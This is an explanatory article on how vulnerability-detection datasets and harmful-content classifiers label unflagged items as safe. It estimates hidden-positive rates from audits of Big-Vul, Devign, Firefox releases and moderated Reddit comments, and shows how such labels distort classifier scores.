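# Unflagged examples as negatives in vulnerability datasets and harmful-content classifiers

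## What does it mean to label something safe because nobody flagged it?

An unflagged negative is a training example labeled "safe" only because nobody has recorded a problem with it. Security researchers create hundreds of thousands of these examples when they assemble datasets of vulnerable code, and people who build classifiers for harmful posts, prompts or documents sometimes create them too. Most of these labels are right, since most code has no security hole and most posts are harmless, but some are wrong, and people using the dataset usually can't tell which.

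A flag here is any recorded sign that an item belongs to the unwanted class, such as a security fix, a moderator's removal, a user's report or a hit from an automatic filter. A hidden positive is a vulnerable or harmful item that was labeled negative because nobody flagged it.

### Classifiers, functions and commits

A binary classifier is a program that sorts items into two classes, conventionally called "positive" and "negative". In security and moderation, the positive class is the unwelcome one, such as vulnerable code or harmful text. Developers give a learning algorithm training examples, each made up of an item's features and a label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), and the algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs fit the labels. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes the traditional version of this task as one where the training data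 contain both classes and every example is labeled. The algorithm has only the labels to tell it which class each example belongs to, so it treats a vulnerable function labeled 0 as an example of safe code.

Vulnerability prediction applies this method to software. *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (Croft, Xie and Babar, 2021) defines it as using past vulnerabilities to classify whole files, single functions or shorter snippets of code as vulnerable or not. The paper notes that training requires examples of both vulnerable and non-vulnerable code.

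In most of the datasets below, each example is a function, a named block of code that does one job, such as reading the header of an image file. Programmers record changes to a project's source code in commits. Each commit is stored with a short message, and anyone can use it to recover the code from before and after the change. A vulnerability-fixing commit repairs a known vulnerability and can be very small. *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) gives the example of the flaw CVE-2017-6435, whose fix only adds a check that a pointer is valid before the program copies memory through it.

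The number in that name comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, or CVE, which the MITRE corporation has maintained since 1999 with money from the US government. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an introduction from the US standards institute, describes the programme as a dictionary of vulnerabilities that people have identified in specific code bases. Each entry has an identifier, a brief description and references such as advisories. According to MITRE's *About CVE Records*, the process of creating an entry begins when someone discovers a potential vulnerability. An undiscovered vulnerability has no entry, and neither does a function that somebody examined and found sound. The list can therefore support a label of 1 (vulnerable), but it has no comparable evidence for a label of 0 (safe).

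### Building Big-Vul

*A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Big-Vul, which became one of the field's standard datasets. In a survey cited in *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), 53 of 81 papers on vulnerability detection used Big-Vul or one of two comparable datasets, Devign and ReVeal.

Fan and colleagues crawled the public CVE entries and saved each one's description, severity score and references. They kept the entries whose references led, along a predictable path, to a commit in a public code repository. For some large products the path was indirect. Google's release pages for Chrome, for example, list security bugs by number, so the team collected the bug numbers and used them to find the matching commits in a copy of Chrome's code on GitHub. Finally, they compared the code before and after each commit.

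The labels came from comparing the code before and after a fixing commit. If the commit changed a function, the earlier version went into the dataset as vulnerable. Functions the commit left unchanged in the same files went in as non-vulnerable, a rule that Le, Du and Babar (2024) state most clearly in *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?*

Suppose a file holds 30 functions and one of them lacks a bounds check. Somebody finds the flaw, it gets a CVE entry, and a developer fixes the function in a commit that changes nothing else. Big-Vul gains one vulnerable function and 29 non-vulnerable ones, although nobody examined the 29 to label them. If one of those 29 also lacks a bounds check, it is still labeled non-vulnerable.

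The dataset covers 3,754 vulnerabilities in 348 projects, which developers fixed in 4,432 commits. Fan and colleagues obtained 11,823 vulnerable and 253,096 non-vulnerable functions from the 8,143 files these commits modified. About 4.5% of the functions are flagged, and each modified file supplied an average of about 31 negatives. Chrome, Linux and Android account for nearly two thirds of the commits.

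Under this rule, a vulnerable function is flagged only if someone discovers and reports the flaw, the flaw receives a CVE entry, a developer fixes it in a commit that changes that function, and the entry links to the commit. When Ouchebara and Dupont downloaded all 404,454 CVE records for VulSpot, a dataset they released in November 2026, they found that 30,773, or under 8%, had a patch link to a commit on GitHub or the Linux kernel's own server. Some of the remaining records concern products whose source code is not public, so they could never have entered such a dataset. But a flaw in public code also goes unflagged if its entry lacks the link, even though the people who reported and fixed it know about it.

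There is still a reasonable case for labeling unflagged code safe. Most code has no vulnerabilities, so the label is usually correct, and it takes no extra work. A dataset that required proof of safety would have very few negatives, because such proof is almost impossible to get. One input that makes a program misbehave is enough to show a flaw, but a search that finds no such input may have tried too few or watched for the wrong symptom. For this reason, Zhang and Chen, who used AI agents to run historical code and test its labels, refuse to call a function non-vulnerable just because an attack on it failed.

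Bekker and Davis call the assumption that all unlabelled data is negative the simplest and "most naive" of those people make about such data, and they say it obviously does not hold. They say it persists because it lets people use standard learning methods without alteration. They compare unlabelled data to medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient is free of. A researcher who treated every missing diagnosis as good health would count many people with diabetes as healthy, because the disease often goes undiagnosed.

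### Devign and the later datasets

*Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) instead takes its negatives from manually reviewed commits to four large C projects: the Linux kernel, the machine emulator QEMU, the network analyser Wireshark and the video library FFmpeg. The team first discarded every commit whose message matched none of a set of security-related keywords. Four professional security researchers then spent about 600 hours, in two rounds, reviewing the remaining 48,687 commits, and judged that 23,355 fixed a vulnerability and 25,332 did not. Functions changed in a fixing commit were labelled vulnerable, and functions changed in a non-fixing commit were labelled non-vulnerable, in both cases as they stood before the change.

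A Devign negative reflects a human judgement about the commit. Someone who decides that a commit repairs no vulnerability has understood what the change does, but may have only glanced at the rest of the function.

Le and colleagues traced a vulnerable function in FFmpeg that the Devign dataset labels "non-vulnerable". The function, which gathers information about media streams, used a counter variable without first giving it a value. The faulty line stayed in the code for 5,121 days, about 14 years, before a developer fixed it, and 258 commits modified the function in that time without changing the line. Devign took the function from one of these commits, which it classed as fixing no vulnerability. Le and colleagues use the term "latent vulnerability" for a flaw that is present in the code before anyone has fixed it. Earlier studies they cite found that vulnerabilities were fixed, on average,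 more than 1,000 days after they were introduced, so any dataset that takes its negatives from ordinary historical code risks the same mislabeling.

The two rules also produce classes that differ in content and relative size. In Devign, both the positives and the negatives are functions that somebody changed, and the classes are close to equal in size. In Big-Vul, the positives are the changed functions and the negatives are the untouched ones, with about 21 negatives for each positive.

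Later datasets have mostly followed Big-Vul, with additions. For *DiverseVul*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) collected fixing commits from websites where developers discuss security issues. They labelled the unchanged functions in the same files non-vulnerable and added the repaired version of each vulnerable function as a further negative. To avoid labelling an exact copy of a vulnerable function non-vulnerable, they processed the vulnerable functions first and then dropped duplicates.

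In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) merged four earlier datasets, including Big-Vul and DiverseVul, into PrimeVul. They focused mainly on the positive class, because commits that fix a vulnerability often also change functions that have no flaw. PrimeVul labels a function vulnerable if it is the only one a security commit changed, if the official description of the vulnerability names it, or if that description names its file and the commit changed nothing else in that file. The negatives are still repaired versions and untouched functions, as in DiverseVul.

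The evidence that a repaired function is safe is better than the evidence for an untouched one, because a developer who knew of a vulnerability has worked on that code. But this evidence concerns only one flaw. VulSpot includes a set of C and C++ functions in pairs, before and after a fix, and in about 9% of the pairs the fix for a later CVE changed the repaired function again. VulSpot also records the origin of each negative, which the older datasets generally do not. In its full C and C++ collection, 93% of the negatives are untouched functions, which Ouchebara and Dupont describe as "only assumed safe".

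| Dataset | Described by | Source of the negatives | Vulnerable | Non-vulnerable | Share labelled vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Fan and colleagues | Untouched functions in files that a fix modified | 11,823 | 253,096 | 4.5% |
| Devign | Zhou and colleagues | Functions changed in commits that fix no vulnerability | 27,652 | 31,313 | 46.9% |
| DiverseVul | Chen and colleagues | Untouched functions in the same files; repaired versions | 18,945 | 330,492 | 5.4% |
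| PrimeVul | Ding and colleagues | Untouched functions from the same commits; repaired versions | 6,968 | 228,800 | 3.0% |
| VulSpot (C/C++) | Ouchebara and Dupont | Up to 20 untouched functions per file; repaired versions; functions that the fix added | 15,932 | 267,429 | 5.6% |

The Devign figures cover all four projects. Zhou and colleagues released the data for two of them, FFmpeg and QEMU.

### Comments that nobody removed

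Content moderation is a close parallel. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict which comments Reddit community moderators remove. Their positives come from an older collection, whose makers recorded comments as users posted them and checked 24 hours later which ones moderators had removed. Their negatives are ordinary comments that they added from archives of the site. A removal corresponds to a security fix, and a comment left online to an untouched function. That comment may have stayed up because it broke no rule, or because no moderator read it. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) drew on the same older collection and reviewed the comments that their models marked for removal but that were labeled as not removed. For one group, they agreed with the models and suspected that moderators had missed the comments.

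### Class prior, label frequency and hidden-positive rate

According to Bekker and Davis, an item can lack a flag either because it is truly negative or because it is positive but the labelling process did not select it. Three quantities describe how these two cases mix.

- The class prior, α, is the share of all items that are truly positive.
- The label frequency, c, is the share of the true positives that carry a flag.
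- The hidden-positive rate, h, is the share of the unflagged items that are truly positive.

The third follows from the other two. Flagged items make up a share αc of the whole, which leaves 1 − αc unflagged. Positives without a flag make up α(1 − c). Dividing the one by the other gives

h = α(1 − c) / (1 − αc).

Take a pool of 10,000 items, functions or comments, of which 500 are truly positive. Flags have reached 100 of the 500. Then α is 5% and c is 20%, and the pool looks like this:

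| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Truly negative | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The hidden-positive rate is 400 out of 9,900, or about 4%. The 5% is plausible for comments, since Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate of around 5% for antisocial behaviour in 97 popular Reddit communities. The 20% is a round number chosen for illustration. The zero in the table is also a simplification because it assumes that every flag is correct, whereas some functions changed by fixing commits are not vulnerable.

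In this pool, 80% of the harmful or vulnerable items are labeled "safe", four for every one labeled correctly. The dataset can still look clean because about 96% of its "safe" labels are correct.

The dataset's builder sees only the bottom row of the table, 100 flagged items and 9,900 unflagged ones. The pool could contain exactly 100 positives, all flagged, which would make h zero, or 1,000 positives with one in ten flagged, which would make h about 9%. Counting flags gives the product αc, here 1%, but not α or c individually. To separate them, somebody has to examine a sample of the unflagged items or make an assumption about how the flags arose.

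It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of counts. For every flagged positive there are (1 − c)/c hidden ones, so

h = (flagged items / unflagged items) × (1 − c)/c.

With c at 20%, the last factor is 4. In the running example, multiplying it by the ratio of 100 flags to 9,900 negatives gives the 4% found above. Big-Vul has proportionally more flags, with 11,823 to 253,096 negatives. If its label frequency were also 20% and all its flags were correct, about 47,000 of its negatives, or nearly 19%, would be hidden positives. The way Fan and colleagues collected the data does not establish that c is 20%. The calculation shows only that, at a given label frequency, a dataset with proportionally more flags has a larger share of hidden positives among its negatives.

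All three quantities describe a particular pool, and resampling that pool changes α and c. Many builders balance their classes, as Kim and colleagues did. Suppose a builder keeps the 100 flagged items from the running example and draws 100 unflagged ones at random. About 4 of the unflagged items will be hidden positives, so h is still 4%. But the new dataset has 104 positives among 200 items, which makes α 52%, and 100 of those positives are flagged, which makes c 96%. This label frequency is less reassuring than it looks because it leaves out the other 396 hidden positives, which are still in the original pool.

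Big-Vul's pool contains only files in which somebody had already found and fixed at least one vulnerability, so the share of vulnerable functions there may differ from the share in files that no security fix has touched.

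## How accurate are the labels in vulnerability datasets?

Both "vulnerable" and "safe" labels contain errors, but researchers have checked the "vulnerable" ones much more. Several teams have re-examined functions labelled vulnerable, and their estimates of the share labelled correctly in Big-Vul range from a quarter to just over half. Functions labelled safe are far more numerous and much harder to check. Most evidence of errors in their labels comes from flaws found after the code was labelled safe.

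### Functions labelled vulnerable

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, randomly sampled 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul. For each function, two security researchers independently read the fixing commit and any CVE report, and decided whether the function was the source of the vulnerability. They judged that it was in 39 of the Big-Vul cases, 47 of the Devign cases and 65 of the DiverseVul cases. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed on 82% of the functions, so the exact figures depend somewhat on who judges the functions.

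Most of the errors come from labeling every function that a fix changes as vulnerable, since a fix often changes code that was never at fault. To stop a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, a developer may give the faulty function a new parameter for the size of the block. Every function that calls it must then be changed to pass that size. Risse and colleagues attributed 29 of the 61 wrong labels in their Big-Vul sample to changes of this kind. Another 19 functions had changed for unrelated reasons, such as edits to white space or comments, and 13 came from commits that fixed no vulnerability. In Devign, 27 of 50 wrong labels came from commits that fixed no vulnerability, although four security researchers had reviewed that dataset's commits by hand.

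Zhang and Chen examined the fix for CVE-2019-11922 in the compression library zstd. The commit changes four functions, and Big-Vul labels all four vulnerable. Three of those labels are wrong, because the commit only adds debugging messages to those functions. The fourth is correct, because that function could write one byte past the end of the output buffer until the commit added a check that the buffer has room.

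Other audits of Big-Vul produced different figures, largely because they used different rules. The DiverseVul paper found only 25% of the labels correct, in a sample that seems to have held just 32 Big-Vul functions. It rejected a label if the flaw spanned several functions and could not be recognised from the labelled function alone. Accepting those cases would have raised the share to 41%, close to the 39% that Risse and colleagues found. In a 2023 audit, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi were more lenient and could also accept a function because it calls a vulnerable one. According to Risse and colleagues, they found 45.7% of the labels inaccurate, which leaves 54% correct.

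### Testing the labels by running the code

Checking labels by reading code requires judgement, so Zhang and Chen tried to trigger the flaws. In VulValidate, their October 2026 audit, they gave an AI agent (Claude Opus 5.0) all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. For each function, the agent tried to rebuild the program as it stood just before the fix, inferred the flaw from the fix, and wrote inputs meant to trigger it. It then ran a successful input on the versions before and after the fix, using tools that report faults such as invalid memory access. The agent could confirm a label only if it could tie an observed fault to the labelled function.

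To overturn a label, the agent had to show that the function and the disputed line had run, and that its tools could have detected the suspected flaw. It also had to explain from the source code why the function withstood the attack, for example because an existing check handled the dangerous input. If the evidence fell short of either requirement, the label stayed undecided.

| Dataset | Correct on manual review | Confirmed by execution | Overturned | Undecided or not measured |
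|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 39 of 100 | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
| Devign | 47 of 100 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| DiverseVul | 65 of 100 | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| PrimeVul | not reviewed | 92.2% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Three tested datasets together | – | 57.2% | 19.0% | 23.8% |

The manual figures in the table come from Risse and colleagues. An undecided label may well be correct, so the confirmed shares are closer to minimums than to estimates.

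Two checks support the agent's decisions. Zhang and Chen reviewed 581 of the cases without seeing the agent's conclusions, and they supported at least 90% of its confirmations and 92% of its corrections in every dataset. The agent's decisions also matched those of Risse and colleagues on 71 (77%) of the 92 Big-Vul functions that both had decided. The two earlier human audits agreed with each other at about the same rate, and chance alone would produce about 50% agreement.

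In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agent confirmed as vulnerable a function that the human reviewers called safe. This is partly because Zhang and Chen accept any real defect in the function, even if it is not the flaw in the CVE entry. In seven of the 17 cases, the reviewers attributed the flaw to another function in the same commit, and in the other ten they judged that the commit was not a security fix. If the agent is right, these functions are vulnerable but entered Big-Vul for the wrong reason.

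Big-Vul's low score is due in large part to how its fixing commits were found. The DiverseVul paper reports that many of Big-Vul's commits from Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and from Android had nothing to do with vulnerabilities. PrimeVul did far better with a stricter rule that relies on single-function commits and official descriptions. Errors among the positives are therefore fairly easy to avoid, though the dataset ends up smaller. PrimeVul has no similar rule for the negatives, because an unreported flaw has no description to consult.

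### What corrected labels do to detector scores

Zhang and Chen then tested five vulnerability detectors against the corrected labels. They mainly compared F1 scores, which are high only when a detector has both high precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and high recall (the share of vulnerable functions it finds).

Without retraining, all five detectors scored lower on the corrected versions of Big-Vul and DiverseVul. F1 fell by 0.04 to 0.27 on Big-Vul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul. The F1 of LineVul, a detector built on a language model for code, dropped from 0.86 to 0.59 on Big-Vul. It still found about 81% of the vulnerable functions, but its precision fell from 0.91 to 0.47. When Zhang and Chen removed the functions whose labels had been overturned from the test, LineVul's precision rose to 0.76, so many of its new false alarms were functions that a fix had changed but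 that were not vulnerable.

Retraining on the corrected labels raised F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset. But when the Big-Vul test left out functions whose labels were overturned, four of the five retrained detectors did worse than the originals. LineVul's score, for example, fell from 0.79 to 0.71. On DiverseVul, four detectors still did better after retraining when those functions were left out. Zhang and Chen trained each detector only once per setting, so small differences may be chance.

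Zhang and Chen also merged the three corrected datasets into one, in which 97% of the functions are labelled non-vulnerable. CodeT5, the best of the five detectors on this merged dataset, found 40% of the vulnerable functions, and 45% of the functions it flagged were labelled vulnerable. Nobody had tested the negatives used to score those flags. Zhang and Chen kept the original "non-vulnerable" labels wherever no other label contradicted them, and they warn that errors among those labels may affect measured precision.

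### Why the safe labels are harder to audit

A reviewer usually can't confirm that a function is safe by reading it alone. In all 151 functions that Risse and colleagues judged vulnerable, the vulnerability depended on something outside the function, such as the values that other code passes in. For example, dividing by an argument is dangerous only if some caller can pass in zero.

They also tried to invent, for each of 90 functions labelled safe, a plausible setting in which it would cause a vulnerability, and succeeded for 82. They did not check whether the real programs ever create such a setting, so this is not an estimate of hidden positives. But it means that an auditor has to examine the surrounding program for nearly every negative. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that most vulnerability labels lack any affordable independent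 check.

Researchers have therefore worked backwards from flaws that came to light later.

### Firefox, release by release

Croft, Babar and Chen (2022), in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, did this for the 22 Firefox releases from 63 to 84. They labelled whole source files instead of functions, with about 9,600 files in each release. The 443 flagged vulnerabilities were the ones that official security advisories disclosed when the next release came out.

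They then searched for vulnerabilities that these flags missed. Developers fix some flaws silently, as ordinary bugs, so those flaws never reach an advisory. To find these, the team searched the bug tracker for keywords taken from the 25 most common types of weakness, and two people read the matching reports and found 474 silent fixes. The team also looked for latent vulnerabilities by checking earlier releases for each disclosed flaw. They counted a file as already vulnerable if it contained every line that the fix would later delete or change, and found 1,341 more vulnerabilities this way.

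If the three groups together were all the positives, the label frequency would be

c = 443 / (443 + 474 + 1,341) = 19.6%,

or about 20%. It has to be read with care, because the totals add up separate counts for each release. A flaw that survived through ten releases appears ten times. The 20% describes a single snapshot: in an average release, about 20 of the 103 vulnerabilities now known had a flag by the time the next release appeared. It does not mean that four fifths of Firefox's vulnerabilities stay secret, since every latent one in the count eventually appeared in an advisory. Without the latent group, 443 of 917 vulnerabilities, or 48%, carried a flag.

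The hidden-positive rate in this dataset is still low. If each of the 1,815 unflagged vulnerabilities is in a separate file, they affect about 0.9% of the roughly 211,000 unflagged file entries. Whole Firefox releases have only about one flag for every 480 files, whereas Big-Vul has one flagged example for every 21 negatives.

### Tracing a flaw back through its history

Le and colleagues applied a similar idea to individual functions in Big-Vul and Devign. They used V-SZZ, a program that searches a project's history for the commit that introduced a vulnerability.

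1. They took a function labelled vulnerable and listed the lines that the fixing commit had deleted or changed.
2. For each line, V-SZZ found the last commit that had touched it and compared the code before and after. If the old and new lines were very similar, it treated the commit as a cosmetic edit or a move and went further back.
3. The search ended at the commit that first added the line. Where different lines led to different commits, Le and colleagues took the earliest.
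4. They collected every version of the function between that commit and the fix, and counted each as a latent vulnerability.
5. They compared the text of these older versions with the functions already in the dataset. An exact match with a function labelled non-vulnerable suggested a hidden positive.

In FFmpeg, for instance, V-SZZ traced one faulty loop back through a spacing-only change, a move into a new function, and a file rename. Simpler tracing programs might have stopped at one of those commits and missed the earlier vulnerable versions.

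| | Big-Vul, without Chromium | Devign |
|---|---|---|
| Functions labelled vulnerable | 5,554 | 19,317 |
| Functions labelled non-vulnerable | 151,801 | 24,369 |
| Older versions traced | 34,700 | 65,536 |
| Traced versions that match a negative | 519 | 4,551 |
| Matches as a share of negatives | 0.3% | 18.7% |

Devign has about 55 times as many matches per negative as Big-Vul. Part of the gap exists because Devign has more fixes to trace, with 5,962 fixing commits for FFmpeg and 4,932 for QEMU, compared with 84 and 1 in Big-Vul. Devign also has far fewer negatives. Together, these differences give Devign about 12 times as many traced versions per negative.

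The rest of the gap, a factor of nearly five, probably reflects where the negatives come from. Devign's negatives come from commits that fix no vulnerability. The tracing method collects such versions because it takes the function as it stood before each commit between the introduction of the flaw and its repair. An untouched function in Big-Vul can match only if it had a different flaw that another commit in the dataset later repaired, and if its text was the same at both commits. The low figure for Big-Vul may therefore reflect the limits of what the method can detect more than the quality of the labels.

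The 18.7% for Devign is probably too high, partly because it counts traced versions, and two versions with identical text could match the same negative. Le and colleagues removed duplicates only later, when they prepared the data for training. The tracing was also sometimes wrong. Two of the researchers checked 140 traced versions by hand and found that nine (6.4%) did not contain the flaw, three in Big-Vul and six in Devign. In one case V-SZZ matched the wrong line, one for a different video format, because the two lines differed by only two characters. The 140 came from all the traced versions, so the error rate could be higher among those that match a negative.

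Wrongly flagged functions are a larger problem than tracing errors. Le and colleagues checked whether each older version had the same flaw as the flagged function, but they describe only tracing mistakes and seem to have assumed that the flagged function was vulnerable. Risse and colleagues found that only 47 in 100 flagged Devign functions were. If the wrongly flagged functions produced matches as often as the others, about half of the 4,551 matches are earlier versions of code that was never vulnerable. Correcting for this and for the tracing errors lowers the estimated share of Devign's negatives that are vulnerable from 18.7% to about 8%.

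### Functions with both labels

Zhang and Chen found contradictory labels by comparing only the text of functions in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, ignoring comments and differences in spacing. Of 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable, 2,707 (10.5%) also appear with the label "non-vulnerable". For 2,210 of these, the conflicting labels are in different datasets.

The "vulnerable" label may often be the wrong one in these 2,707 cases, so they shouldn't all be counted as hidden positives. If a fixing commit changes only the spacing in a function, DiverseVul labels the earlier version vulnerable and the later one safe, although the two are identical once spacing is ignored. The dataset's makers found labels of this kind on about 4% of the DiverseVul functions they examined. Both labels could also be correct if the code that calls the function changed between the two versions.

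### Old bugs that AI found in 2026

All these methods miss flaws that nobody had found by the time of the study. Firefox again gives some idea of how many there can be. Mozilla's April 2026 announcement, *The zero-days are numbered*, lists fixes in Firefox 150 for 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had identified. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148.

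Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains the method. Engineers pointed the model at a particular file, told it that the code contained a bug, and asked for a test case that would trigger it. They then ran the test to separate real bugs from plausible but mistaken reports. Firefox developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month during 2025 and 423 in April 2026, including the 271.

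Firefox was already among the most heavily tested programs in the world. Its developers had long used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and outside researchers had tested it too. Years of fuzzing had failed to detect one of the newly found bugs, which was in the code for HTML tables. Another, in the code for form labels, was 15 years old, and a third was 20.

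The two oldest bugs were therefore present in all 22 releases that Croft and colleagues studied, but nobody knew about them then, so they could not be counted. The published examples do not show how many of the 271 go back that far. If 100 of them did, they would add 2,200 entries to the Firefox count and lower the label frequency from about 20% to about 10%.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases high ratings on symptoms such as memory faults and generally does not build working attacks. An attacker would usually need to combine several of these bugs to take over the browser, but they are still security flaws by the standard most vulnerability datasets use. Mozilla's engineers say they have not yet found all the latent bugs in Firefox.

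### Why the counts are minimums

Apart from wrong labels and mistaken matches, every count of hidden positives here is an underestimate. Both tracing methods need a line that the fix deleted or changed, so they cannot trace a vulnerability into older versions when the fix only adds a missing check, as with CVE-2017-6435. Croft and colleagues left such cases out of the latent count because they could not verify them. Their keyword search also missed silent fixes whose reports did not contain the keywords.

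In the Firefox study, later releases had fewer subsequent fixes to trace back to them, which may help explain why the number of latent vulnerabilities per release ranges from 0 to 152. Le and colleagues could find older versions only of functions whose repair was already in the dataset, so they could not find flaws that developers had silently fixed or that nobody had noticed.

### How hidden vulnerabilities differ from reported ones

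Croft and colleagues found that the time a vulnerability in Firefox stayed hidden varied significantly with its type, so the hidden vulnerabilities were not a random sample of all vulnerabilities. If they had been, a classifier could still have learned what they look like from the reported ones.

| Type of flaw | Cases | Average time latent |
|---|---|---|
| Use after free (the program uses memory it has already released) | 38 | 246 days |
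| Improper authentication | 13 | 229 days |
| Buffer overflow | 242 | 209 days |
| Information exposure | 31 | 113 days |
| Origin validation error | 10 | 33 days |
| Improper input validation | 19 | 26 days |

Buffer overflows stayed hidden about eight times as long as failures to validate input, so they remain in files labelled clean for more releases. The figures for several of the rarer types are based on few cases, and the keyword search may have been biased towards some types.

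Location also mattered. Unflagged vulnerabilities were more common than reported ones in the folders for media and for communication between processes, and some files there had stayed vulnerable for a very long time. The 2026 findings fit this pattern, since several of the examples Mozilla published involve messages between the restricted process that displays a web page and the more privileged process that runs the browser. Its engineers say such bugs are very hard to find by fuzzing. Training data based on the reported flaws would contain few examples from such code labelled vulnerable and many labelled safe.

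### Big-Vul's positives and negatives

Big-Vul's best-documented errors are in its positives. Zhang and Chen overturned 4,730 of its "vulnerable" labels after running the code in each case, whereas Le and colleagues found at most 519 negatives that match a known flaw.

But the difference is partly due to which labels people have checked. A function labelled vulnerable comes with a fix that indicates what the flaw should be, and Zhang and Chen's agent relied on that fix. Their audit cost about $60,000, or $1.70 per function. At the same price, testing all 253,096 of Big-Vul's negatives would cost about $420,000, which is not prohibitive. But the agent would have no fix to start from, so it would have to search each function for any flaw.

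Errors among the positives also lower the estimate of hidden positives among the negatives. The estimate of 47,000, at a label frequency of 20%, holds only if every flag in Big-Vul is correct. If only the 40.5% of flags that Zhang and Chen confirmed are correct, the same label frequency gives about 19,000 hidden positives, or 7.6% of the negatives. If all the undecided flags are correct too, the estimate is about 27,000, or 10.6%.

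Even these lower figures use a label frequency from Firefox, where it describes whole files and the vulnerabilities known by the next release. Big-Vul's label frequency could be quite different. The 519 matches imply a hidden-positive rate of roughly 0.3% in the part of the dataset that Le and colleagues examined. The true rate might be higher, mostly for reasons their method could not have detected.

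## What do hidden positives do to a classifier and its test scores?

A classifier trained with unflagged examples as negatives learns to predict which items get flagged. Its ability to find vulnerable or harmful items depends on how the flags are spread among those items. The test labels usually come from the same flags, so they can be wrong on the same items as the classifier.

### What the classifier learns to predict

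If every flag is correct, an item carries one only when it is positive and somebody flagged it. For an item with features x, the probability of a flag is therefore a product:

P(flag | x) = e(x) · P(positive | x).

The propensity e(x) is the probability that a positive item with features x gets flagged. The label frequency c is the average propensity over all positives.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 comments that the classifier can't distinguish. Of these, 900 are harmful, and moderators removed 180 of the 900. The probability of harm is 90% and the propensity, the share of harmful comments that were removed, is 20%. Their product is 18%, so 180 comments are labelled 1, the other 820 are labelled 0, and the score that fits these labels best is 0.18. More comments labelled in the same way would only bring the score closer to 0.18.

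### When every positive is equally likely to be flagged

Most methods for learning from positive and unlabelled data assume that flags are "selected completely at random", or SCAR. As Bekker and Davis define it, every positive then has the same chance of a flag whatever its features, so e(x) = c and

P(flag | x) = c · P(positive | x).

Every score shrinks by the same factor, so a comment that is more likely to be harmful than another still gets the higher score. For a moderator who only wants the 500 most suspicious comments, the only problem is the extra errors that come from having fewer known positives to train on.

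A fixed threshold, however, can fail. If c is 20%, an ideal model gives even a certain positive a score of only 0.20, so a program that marks everything above 0.5 would mark nothing. Someone who knows c can divide the scores by it or lower the threshold to 0.1.

Balancing the classes hides this problem but would make the classifier raise many false alarms on the original pool. With 100 flagged and 100 unflagged items in the running example, an item certain to be positive would score about 0.96. But any item with more than a 5% chance of being positive in the original pool would also pass the 0.5 threshold.

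### When some positives are flagged more often than others

In the more general case, confusingly called "selected at random" (SAR), the chance of a flag depends on the item's features. Bekker and Davis give the example of a sick person, whose chance of seeing a doctor depends on their income and the severity of their symptoms.

Suppose a forum has two kinds of harmful comment. Moderators remove 50% of threats but only 2% of coded abuse, which uses innocent-looking words. An ideal model trained on these removals gives a score of 0.02 to a comment that is certainly coded abuse, and 0.05 to a comment that has a 10% chance of being a threat. Any comment with more than a 4% chance of being a threat ranks above even the clearest coded abuse.

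Dividing all the scores by c cannot fix this, because it leaves their order unchanged. The moderators would have to divide by 0.5 for threats and by 0.02 for coded abuse, which requires knowing both rates. Lowering the threshold does not help much either, because a classifier with a threshold of 0.01 would flag not only comments with at least a 50% chance of being coded abuse but also every comment with at least a 2% chance of being a threat.

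Uneven flagging does not always change the order in which a classifier ranks examples. Bekker and Davis describe a special case in which the most obvious positives are the most likely to be flagged. The propensity, which is the chance that a positive gets flagged, then rises with the probability of being positive, so the product of the two ranks examples in the same order. This assumption may be realistic where harmful comments differ only in how blatant they are. It fails when a whole category is clearly harmful to anyone who understands it but rarely gets reported. It probably fails for code too, since some types of flaw in Firefox stayed hidden much longer than others.

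### Precision and recall with flags as the truth

Hidden positives also distort test scores. In the running example, a classifier might mark 450 of the 10,000 items as positive, 400 of them correctly. Its true precision is then 400/450, or 89%, and its true recall is 400/500, or 80%.

If every positive had the same 20% chance of being flagged, about 80 of the 400 positives the classifier found would be flagged. A tester who treats flags as the truth would count those 80 as correct and the other 370 items the classifier marked positive as false alarms. Measured precision would be 80/450, or about 18%. Measured recall would still be right, because the classifier found 80 of the 100 flagged items. F1 would fall from 0.84 to 0.29.

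Two formulas cover the general case. Let c_found be the share of the positives marked by the classifier that carry a flag. Then

measured precision = true precision × c_found,

measured recall = true recall × c_found / c.

Under SCAR, c_found equals c, apart from random variation. Measured recall is then correct, but measured precision is the true precision multiplied by c. In the running example, even a perfect classifier would have a measured precision of only 20%.

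*Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) reports an experiment on vulnerability detectors. The researchers took code that people considered safe at a given date but later found vulnerable, and added it to the test set labeled as safe. Recall stayed the same for most models and datasets, while precision dropped. The models had correctly classified most of the added code as vulnerable, but these answers counted as false alarms because of the old labels.

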